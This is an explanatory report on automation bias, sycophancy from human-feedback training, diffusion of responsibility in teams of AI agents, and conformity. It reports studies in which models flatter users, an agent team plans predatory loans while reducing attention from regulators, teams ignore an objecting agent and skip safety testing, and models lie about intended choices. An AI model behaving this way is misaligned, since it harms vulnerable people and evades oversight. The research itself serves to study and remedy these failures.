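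Four of the five candidates were men with similarly strong work histories, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. In the remaining scenarios, participants chose three of the four qualified men, so they had to favour one group.

Everyone completed one scenario without AI advice. They then saw simulated advice that was even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers set the moderate level by measuring how often three real language models preferred White candidates. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. After exclusions, 1,526 scenarios remained. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, the estimated results were:

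| AI advice | Chance that a participant favoured White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Even-handed | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of White candidates | 75% |
| Severely in favour of White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 25% |
| Severely against White candidates | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its own. When it was severely biased, they resisted slightly, and a little more for low-status jobs, where they followed it about 85% of the time. In some conditions, the AI's advice affected even participants who rated it as poor. Participants' hiring experience and their own associations between race and status made no detectable difference.

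These are large effects, but the design made it easy to follow the AI. The candidates were equally qualified, so a participant could reasonably use the advice to break a tie, and received the same payment either way. Participants who saw only four sets of candidates also had little chance of noticing moderate bias. The experiment shows that human reviewers can reproduce a tool's bias in their own choices, but not that they would reject a much better candidate because an AI told them to.

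The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with professionals who had money at stake, and found much less reliance on the AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose one from each pair to hire or lend to, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

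A third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that used applicants' gender and nationality, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. Both systems displayed the weight they gave each factor.

Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, although the researchers had trained the models on the same pool of applicants, which probably inflated the AI's accuracy. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

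The professionals relied only weakly on the AI's advice, but it still changed who was selected because it pushed hundreds of decisions in the same direction. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the biased, generic AI they tended to favour men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians.

The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. Everyone who used the generic AI received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning reduced reliance. The warning clearly did not prevent discrimination, which is discouraging for a law that relies on awareness.

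In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer when making such decisions at work, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted more guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without that feedback, reviewers can't learn whether they trust the system too much or too little.

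The two studies differ in too many ways to show why reliance was high in one and low in the other. The professionals might have been more independent because they knew their field, had a financial reason to think, or could see differences between applicants. An employer therefore can't assume that its reviewers will defer to a tool or that they will ignore it, and would have to measure how much they rely on it.

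### How raters' biases enter a model

People also judge AI output while a model is still in training, and their biases can become part of the model. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, r. A standard formula is:

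chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

In this formula e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce answers with higher scores.

Training a model on human ratings can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one agrees with the user and raters choose it 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.41. A model trained only to maximise its score would give the agreeable answer every time.

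Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the idealised mathematics, training multiplies the original odds of the agreeable answer by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that originally gave each answer half the time would then give the agreeable one 98% of the time.

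Sycophancy of this kind appears in real preference data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined comparisons that Anthropic collected to train its models. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether a rater preferred it. Raters also sometimes chose a well-written answer that supported a user's mistake over a correct one. This may be confirmation bias if the raters shared the mistake, or they may have been unable to tell which answer was right.

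In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Users still appear to reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more inclined to use the model again. A company that trains models on such ratings would favour advice that makes users' disputes harder to resolve.

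Sycophancy can also arise without human raters. Perez, Ringer and colleagues reported in 2022 that models repeated users' opinions back to them even before any training on human preferences, presumably because people often agree with each other in the text the models learned from. Replacing the raters would therefore not necessarily remove sycophancy, although training on better ratings could.

### The missing evidence on fairness auditors

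Direct evidence about the biases of fairness auditors is scarce. The experiments above tested people who make individual hiring or lending decisions, whereas an auditor chooses data, groups and measures and interprets the results. Studies of financial auditors show that professional training does not remove bias, but they mostly concern the influence of a client's fees.

Vakali and Tantalaki match mental shortcuts to the stages of an AI system's development where they could introduce biases. One shortcut, the availability heuristic, leads people to give too much weight to whatever is easiest to recall or obtain. For example, developers may train a model on a convenient dataset even though it includes few people with darker skin. An auditor who tests the model on a similar dataset will miss the problem. Their account of how errors could arise is plausible, but Vakali and Tantalaki do not measure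 how often auditors make them.

Auditors can make such errors at many points, for instance when they choose a cut-off score, which made a large difference in the Texas school district study. An auditor who expected a tool to be fair might stop after the first reassuring cut-off, while one who expected discrimination might keep trying others until a gap appeared, and both could report their calculations accurately.

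Researchers could test whether an earlier audit biases later ones by giving professional auditors identical data and telling half of them that a previous audit had found no problems. If that half ran fewer checks or reached more favourable conclusions, the earlier report would have biased them. In the meantime, regulators could limit any such bias by requiring auditors to specify, before they see the results, which groups, measures and cut-offs they will use.

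### Remedies that researchers have tested

A natural remedy for anchoring is to ask reviewers to make their own decision before they see the AI's. Herrmann recommends this to make reviewers more likely to reject bad advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it alongside other designs that slow people down. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants rated the most effective designs least favourably, so an employer that chose software based on staff preferences might reject the most effective designs.

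Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also make people ignore good advice. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. In terms of the earlier formula, deciding first may increase both the errors a reviewer corrects and the correct recommendations they overturn. It suits tasks that people do well on their own and could be harmful where the AI is much better.

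Training has a weaker record. Green reports that automation bias persists even after people receive training and explicit instructions to check the machine. In a 2025 trial with results consistent with this, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, and asked them to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those who received correct advice. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial shows that it did not fully protect them but can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

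In the University of Washington experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that companies use in training on unconscious bias. Their preferences for candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes rose by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between the groups was statistically significant. The increase was also much smaller than the effect of the AI's advice.

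Explanations and practice don't reliably solve the problem either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Training that includes machine failures is more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) asked 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. This was a small study of a much simpler machine, but it suggests that experiencing a failure changes people's behaviour more than hearing that failures are possible.

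Planting errors for checkers to find applies the same idea during real work. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine, which keeps threats from becoming too rare and shows who misses them. In further visual search experiments in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again. The practice made people readier to report a target rather than better at seeing one, so it could also produce more false alarms.

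Researchers have not shown how well seeded errors would work for reviewers of AI hiring tools, but an employer could use them to measure its own process. Over several months, the hospital could give Maria 40 applications on which the tool's recommendation was deliberately wrong, without letting any real applicant's outcome depend on them. If she corrected half, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 65%, which is precise enough to identify a check that catches few errors. The hospital would also need to measure how often she overturned correct recommendations. With an estimate of the tool's own error rate, it could then work out whether her review reduced mistakes overall.

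## Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

Maria checks applications alone. If the hospital asked three recruiters to check each one, it might expect to catch more errors, but each recruiter might take less care because the other two could find the mistake. Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when people do less to prevent a harm because others could act. Companies now divide work among AI agents as well as among people, and researchers have begun to test whether the agents behave the same way.

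### The 1968 experiment and later evidence

In 1964, a man murdered Kitty Genovese near her home in New York. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched without helping. Historians later found this badly exaggerated, but the story led two psychologists to study why bystanders fail to act.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. During the conversation, the students heard a recording of what seemed to be another participant having an epileptic seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% reported the seizure before the recording ended. This fell to 62% among those who believed one other student was listening, and 31% among those who believed four were.

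These figures describe each student's chance of acting, which is not the same as the victim's chance of getting help. If five people had really been listening, and each had acted independently with a probability of 0.31, the chance that at least one would report the seizure would be:

1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84

The same calculation gives 0.86 for two listeners, compared with the figure of 0.85 for one. On these assumptions, the victim would have been about as well off with a larger group, even though each member did less.

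Latané and Darley later described the steps that come before helping. According to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, a person must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency and decide that they are responsible for acting. Diffusion of responsibility affects the third step. In a crowd, people may also fail at the second step because they see others staying calm and conclude that nothing is wrong.

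Later studies confirmed the effect but limited its scope. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the presence of others reduced helping less in dangerous emergencies than in non-dangerous ones. In 2020, Richard Philpot and colleagues published an analysis of security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten of the conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present.

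The footage disproves the popular belief that crowds usually stand by, but it can't show what each person would have done alone, so it doesn't disprove diffusion of responsibility. Even if each person in a group of ten is less willing to help than they would be alone, the group may still be more likely to produce at least one helper than a single person would. An AI team could benefit from numbers in the same way, so evidence that each agent does less would not be enough to show that the team is less safe.

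### Loafing and blame

Diffusion of responsibility is easy to confuse with social loafing, the tendency of people to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. In 1979, Latané, Williams and Harkins asked people to clap and shout, and found that each person made less noise in a group. People who loaf put less effort into work they have already accepted, whereas diffusion of responsibility affects whether anyone takes on a problem. Eight programmers are loafing if they write careless code because nobody will know whose it is. If they write excellent code but never check whether the parts work together, the cause may be diffusion of responsibility.

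Some computer scientists use the same term for a way of assigning blame. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, count an agent as responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse if two or more agents had such a strategy. For example, if the US president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto.

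Naumov and Tao prove that, when agents decide in turn and know all the earlier choices, only an "elected dictatorship" can avoid diffusion in this sense. Such a procedure always reaches a point at which one agent can choose any of the possible outcomes. With only two agents, one of them must have that power from the start.

The theorem identifies who could have prevented an outcome. It doesn't predict who would have tried, so its result is the same for a conscientious group as for one that ignored every problem. Still, the formal approach draws attention to an agent's powers, which psychologists may overlook. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, discuss US states where a prisoner on death row can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse, neither could have guaranteed a different result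 alone, so by this definition nobody is responsible. An AI agent that finds a dangerous fault in a file it has no permission to edit may be in a similar position, where telling it to feel responsible would not help.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Economists don't need to assume that people feel less responsible to explain why they leave a problem to others. In the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, everyone in a group receives a benefit b if at least one person acts, but each person who acts loses c, so everyone wants someone else to act.

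Suppose there are n people, who can't communicate and who each fail to act with probability q. A person who acts receives b − c. A person who waits receives b unless all the others also wait, so their average payoff is b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, these two payoffs are equal, which gives:

qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

chance that nobody acts = qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, the results are:

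| People | Chance that each person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 9 | 18% | 16% |

In the model, a person alone always acts because acting leaves them better off. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 20%. In the camera footage, by contrast, larger groups were more likely to produce a helper.

A group of any size can avoid the dilemma by agreeing in advance on who will act. If everyone knows it is Anna's job, Anna can't expect anyone else to do it, so she does it and the others don't have to.

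### Do AI agents pay a cost for acting?

A human bystander who steps in may get hurt or have to appear in court, but an AI agent that stops to test a colleague's code faces neither risk. The test uses computing time, which the company pays for.

Researchers can write a private cost into agents' instructions. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game in which each of two agents faces a choice with one hidden dangerous option. Only the other agent can find out which option is dangerous, and to do so it must pay a fee and give up 0.35 points it could earn on its own question.

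In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner so that finding the danger always led to success, which earned the pair 1 point, and varied the agent's share of that point. With a fee of 0.10, the agent loses 0.45 points by finding the danger. An agent maximising only its own score would therefore find the danger only if its share was above 45%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came very close to this prediction. Its switching point differed from the calculated one by an average of 0.013 across nine fees. Claude Fable 5 understood the payoffs perfectly but still found the danger in 97.9% of the decisions in which doing so lowered its score. This apparent generosity depended on the set-up, because when both agents played freely, Fable 5 looked for the danger only 55.6% of the time with no fee and 5.6% of the time with a fee of 0.15.

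A loss defined in their instructions can thus influence some models, but it is less clear that adding agents makes each one less willing to accept that loss. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models played a volunteer's dilemma in groups of three to ten. The rate at which they lied about their intended choice stayed between 35% and 41%, with no trend as groups grew. This rate measures broken promises rather than helping, so it does not show whether models help less in larger groups.

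The volunteer's dilemma poorly explains the results of most of the team experiments below, because the agents shared a goal and had no individual scores to protect. Training may have given them a habit that discourages volunteering as a personal penalty would, for instance if developers rewarded models for finishing an assigned task quickly, but researchers would have to demonstrate that habit separately.

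### Agent teams as consultants

Shen and colleagues compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting requests from imaginary clients, based on conduct that ten US federal agencies had penalised, and the other two involved software. In one consulting task, a regional bank wanted more profit from consumer loans, and its most profitable customers were people with poor credit who paid high interest rates.

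Shen and colleagues describe a team of Claude Opus 4.1 agents that proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them 18-month loans that refinanced automatically. The team also planned how to reduce attention from regulators. When a single agent running on the same model received the same request, it refused to target those customers and suggested programmes to improve their finances instead.

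A language model graded each proposal from 1 to 7 against the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on average. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more requests, and refusals received very high ethics scores. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

The language model grader might have preferred cautious wording, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human raters gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with the language model's 0.85 and 0.42. Human and machine scores for individual proposals agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.57, and the raters were crowdworkers rather than ethicists. Still, the human ratings confirmed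 that the teams' proposals were worse, even if the language model somewhat exaggerated the difference.

Transcripts suggested two causes. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those with a narrow one, such as financial projections, often completed their part without considering what it was for. When an agent did object, others sometimes ignored its emails and stopped writing to it. Only the first pattern looks like diffusion of responsibility, because in the second an agent did take responsibility and the group shut it out.

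Shen and colleagues also generated 90 consulting teams that varied in size (3 to 16 agents), hierarchy, roles and lines of communication. These features had little effect on ethics scores, while the share of agents instructed to disregard ethics mattered much more. If the agents behaved like the students in the intercom experiment, larger teams should have scored noticeably worse. Most of the drop in scores may occur between one agent and three, but the result gives little support to a simple bystander effect.

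The gap also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in consulting and in one of the two software tasks, but not the other. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap.

### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the mechanism in more detail, starting with hospital software. The agents had to write a program to read an intensive-care patient's record and decide whether to treat the patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 described patients with sepsis.

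Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Catching 95% of 28 cases means treating at least 27 patients, so even a perfect program would have an average cost of:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to decide how many lives to risk to save money. Srinivasan and colleagues used the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score. This score measures caution rather than overall quality, since a program that treated everyone would score 100%.

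In the team version, the project manager gave each of the eight coders one part of the program. The coders worked in shared files but could not message each other. All nine agents in a run used the same model, and the researchers ran each version about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The difference was about 1 percentage point with Sonnet 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1, 35 with Opus 4.6, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 59 with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. A company that tested only a single Mythos agent would have missed this drop.

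To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcript of each run and determine whether any agent had tried the complete program on real data, whether any had seen it miss sepsis patients and, if so, whether any had tried to fix it. These questions resemble the steps Latané and Darley described, because an agent can fail to notice a problem or notice it and leave it to someone else.

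With Mythos Preview, teams tested the whole program less often than single agents, found harm less often and were less likely to attempt a repair when they found it. The comparison counted a run as tested if even one agent had tested the program, so a team had nine chances to pass. Greater numbers did not make up for individual reluctance here, although by the earlier calculation they did in the intercom experiment.

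The researchers then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a difference an intermediate step can account for. Across the five models, single agents caught 24.1 points more cases than teams. After adjusting for testing, the difference was 18.4 points. Adjusting for the discovery of harm as well reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempted repairs reduced it to 3.9, which was no longer statistically significant. The three behaviours together therefore accounted for:

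(24.1 − 3.9) ÷ 24.1 ≈ 84%

Most of the reduction came at the last step, so getting someone to repair a known fault may matter more than getting someone to look for faults.

The 84% does not prove causation, because Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned runs to single agents or teams, but not to testing or repairs. Unusually cautious agents might test more and also write a more cautious program for other reasons. The model that read the transcripts also had access to the number of patients the finished program had missed. This could have influenced its answers, although it had to support each positive answer with a quotation.

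### A safety lead and a safety document

The researchers tried several obvious remedies: they added reviewers who had to approve each coder's work, had coders review one another, and made the manager the reviewer. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview but was unreliable overall.

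They also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it found, whoever had caused it. This didn't work either, and neither did requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do.

Giving the job to one agent was more effective. The manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to change any file. This raised the team's safety score by an average of 26.4 points, slightly more than the single agent's 24.1-point advantage. However, naming a lead was unreliable with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1.

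In a separate condition, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The document raised scores by 15.2 points on average. It did not make agents more likely to test the program or discover harm, and the three behaviours explained only 6% of its benefit. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious in its own part of the work.

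Using the lead and the document together raised scores by 31.8 points and was the only remedy that reliably brought teams to the level of single agents. With Mythos Preview, the increase was 84 points, so the original Mythos teams must have caught fewer than 16% of cases on average.

The lead has a human precedent. A Dartmouth website advises victims to speak to one particular person in a crowd, because singling someone out reduces diffusion of responsibility. Agreeing on who will act also solves the volunteer's dilemma. A bystander can usually call an ambulance without permission, but the lead also needed the power to change other agents' work. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore credit both awareness of the safety goal and the authority to pursue it.

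### Weaker results outside the hospital

The second software task was to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, half of which contained misinformation. False articles generally attracted more readers, so agents again had to choose between safety and a business goal. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower teams scored than single agents on each task:

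| Claude model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicts how well its teams will behave on another.

Diffusion of responsibility was also a much weaker explanation on the news task. Testing, discovery and repair accounted for 16% of the single agents' advantage, a share that was not quite statistically significant. Agents in ordinary teams noticed harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, so they seldom had a known problem to ignore. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the advantage only with Opus 4.7.

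The safety lead alone raised scores by 1.5 points on average. When teams also had the safety document, they scored within a few points of single agents on every model except Opus 4.6, where an 8-point gap remained. The evidence therefore supports the combined remedy more strongly than the explanation for it.

Adding an independent ethics lead also worked in the consulting tasks, raising Opus 4.1 teams above the single-agent level. But all of these models are from Anthropic, whose Fellows Program supported the work. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with the GPT models they tried, so other companies' models may not need the same remedy or may respond to it differently.

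### Obeying a narrow job description

A simpler explanation is that the coders were doing what the manager told them. An agent that is told to write one module, and writes it well, has followed its instructions. Developers train agents to stay within an assigned task for good reason, since an agent that rewrites other people's files at will can cause serious damage. Shen and colleagues found that when a manager divided a job into parts, goals missing from the description of a part tended to disappear from the work.

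An agent that ignores a wider problem because its assignment is narrow would do so even if it worked alone, whereas diffusion of responsibility depends on the presence of others. Students in the intercom experiment all heard the same seizure and had the same opportunity to report it, and only the number of other people they believed were listening changed.

The best evidence against the simpler explanation, that agents neglected safety only because their instructions were narrow, is that widening every agent's instructions didn't solve the problem, while widening one agent's often did. A psychologist would expect this, since telling everyone in a crowd to help leaves each person free to wait for the others. There may also be a practical reason, since a coder that finishes early may have no complete program to test, while a safety lead's job continues until the parts are together.

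Asking agents how responsible they are would not establish whether responsibility diffuses in a team. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents made risky decisions in pairs and stated how responsible they were, but their answers had little connection with their behaviour.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving agents identical narrow assignments and changing only how many other agents they are told could fix a fault. If their behaviour stayed the same, the narrow assignment would be the cause. If they did less as the number rose, that would be diffusion of responsibility in the original sense. Until someone runs this experiment, the term is a reasonable description of what went wrong in the sepsis teams, but narrow assignments probably explain much of the failure.

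### An AI "bystander effect" that resembles conformity

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave three models a puzzle that required linking several facts from a computer log, and included a wrong answer that the models could copy. They then varied the number of supposed auditors, telling the models that zero, one, two, three or five other AI systems would check their work. These auditors did not exist.

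Adding one auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and material. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of conversations fell from 98% to 25%. The model adopted the wrong answer in only 7% of those cases, so the drop may be closer to loafing or to abandoning the task.

Accuracy fell more widely with two auditors. On material from software projects, GPT-5.4 dropped from 100% to 23%. But when there were two or more auditors, Shehata and Li also told the model that the auditors had unanimously agreed on the wrong answer. Yielding to a majority is conformity, a different process from leaving a job to others. With five auditors, accuracy rose to 37%, although a bystander effect should have lowered it further. The experiment had no condition with several auditors who expressed no opinion, so it provides little evidence about diffusion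 of responsibility, despite the paper's title. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected in every condition.

### When each agent works for someone else

The agents in the sepsis team had one employer. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each worked for a different person but had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Across 77 scenarios, the study compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone.

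In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent running jobs overnight, and their shared budget was too small to run all the jobs. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64% and teams whose agents could message each other scored 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 32% and 12%.

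Many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and the number of active agents also fell, from about 2.6 to 1.6. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, but the number of active agents rose from 3.3 to 4.

This result is the closest of these to the original bystander finding, because participation fell as the group grew. But teams of different sizes worked on different scenarios, which could explain part of the decline. When money is short, an agent may also wait out of consideration because another person's job is more urgent, which isn't the same as leaving its duty to someone else.

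Adding a lead with no jobs of its own helped Claude teams of every size. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, though teams of sixteen did not. This fits the idea that nobody had taken responsibility for setting priorities.

Teams did not always need a lead. In a related task, four agents had to get code changes approved before a deadline. A lead with a clear list of priorities raised the result to 97% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for the Opus 5 coordinator and 93% for the Sonnet 5 coordinator. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead when they all had the list.

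In the simulated clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients in a full calendar, then rebook the patients they displaced. When Opus 5 teams missed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts in 80% of cases. In 57%, the agent handling the patient had them but did not make the booking. Often it had chosen a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Stricter instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% with a coordinator. These agents had accepted responsibility for their patients but followed a poor rule, so naming a lead would not have addressed the cause.

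Putting one agent in charge made little difference when teams of agents placed group food orders and travel bookings. One user would make a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the agent completing the order often did so before reading that request. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed. The teams succeeded in 45.5% of reruns when nothing was changed, and in 47.4% when only a lead agent could complete the order. They succeeded in 73.1% when the software refused to complete an order until the agent had read its messages.

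The remedy therefore has to match the cause. An organisation can appoint a safety lead only if it controls the team, but agents that meet through a shared calendar or codebase may belong to people who have never spoken to each other. The company that runs the calendar could still require agents to read their messages before making a change.

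## Conformity and groupthink among AI agents and review panels

Organisations often ask several people or AI systems to judge the same question, hoping that the majority will be right when one of them is wrong. A company might ask five reviewers whether a model is safe to release. Their vote is less useful if they change their answers to match each other, which psychologists call conformity, or if they share blind spots that would lead them to the same mistake even when working separately.

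### Asch's line experiment

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch. On certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real participant's turn. Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that participants gave a wrong answer on 36.8% of these trials, and that 44 later replications averaged 25%. In their own replication at the University of Bern, the figure was 33%, or 25% when they paid participants for correct answers.

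In a version of his experiment that Asch reported in 1951, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one other person gave the correct answer.

In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. Informational conformity means yielding because the others may be right, and normative conformity means yielding to fit in or avoid conflict. Suppose a safety reviewer withdraws an objection after four colleagues approve a model. She may have decided they know something she doesn't, or she may not want to be the person who delays the launch.

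Researchers separate the two by comparing answers given in public with answers given in private. A person who goes along with the group aloud but not on paper was probably trying to fit in. The comparison is imperfect because, as *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out, experimenters usually compare different people in the two conditions, and those who answer privately still hear everyone else answer aloud.

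Informational conformity can be sensible. Suppose all five reviewers are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the four colleagues reached their view independently. If she started with no reason to favour either answer, the odds that they are right and she is wrong are:

(0.9⁴ × 0.1) ÷ (0.1⁴ × 0.9) = 729 to 1

But if the four always make the same mistakes, their answers count as one, and the odds are even. So she needs to know how her colleagues reached their answers as well as how many disagree with her.

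### Janis's theory of groupthink

Irving Janis introduced the idea of groupthink in a 1971 magazine article to describe how members of a close-knit group think when their wish for agreement outweighs a realistic look at the alternatives. According to EBSCO's *Groupthink*, he drew much of the theory from case studies of groups that advised four US presidents. He also listed symptoms, such as members acting as "mindguards" by keeping unwelcome information from the group.

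Groupthink theory became famous much faster than researchers tested it. Montgomery College's *Groupthink* counts fewer than two dozen studies of the phenomenon itself between 1972 and 1998. There were so few partly because experiments on groups are difficult and the theory has many variables. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues wrote that experiments had provided "only weak support" for the theory. Their own experiment did produce poor group decisions by giving groups a shared label and threatening members' self-esteem. This supports a narrower theory, in which members protect a favourable image of the group.

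Reviewers have disagreed about how much of Janis's theory is worth keeping. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, concluded that the theory had been a valuable source of ideas for research. Fuller and Aldag (1998), writing as devil's advocates in *Organizational Tonypandy*, called the experience with groupthink "an unfortunate episode". Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, complained that textbooks present the theory as fact, and noted that people have blamed groupthink for events as different as the Salem witch trials and Volkswagen's emissions scandal.

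Groupthink explanations are easy to produce after a failure. An analyst who knows that a decision went badly can usually find a confident leader and a doubter who kept quiet, but might find both behind a successful decision too. The evidence for conformity is much stronger, and most experiments on AI concern conformity rather than groupthink.

### Asch's experiment with language models

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave 11 models 3,299 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after scripted answers from six other agents. When the six agents gave a wrong answer, the largest models from five families gave wrong answers to 23.5% of the questions they had got right alone. The share rose to 31.3% when the other agents had been right in earlier rounds.

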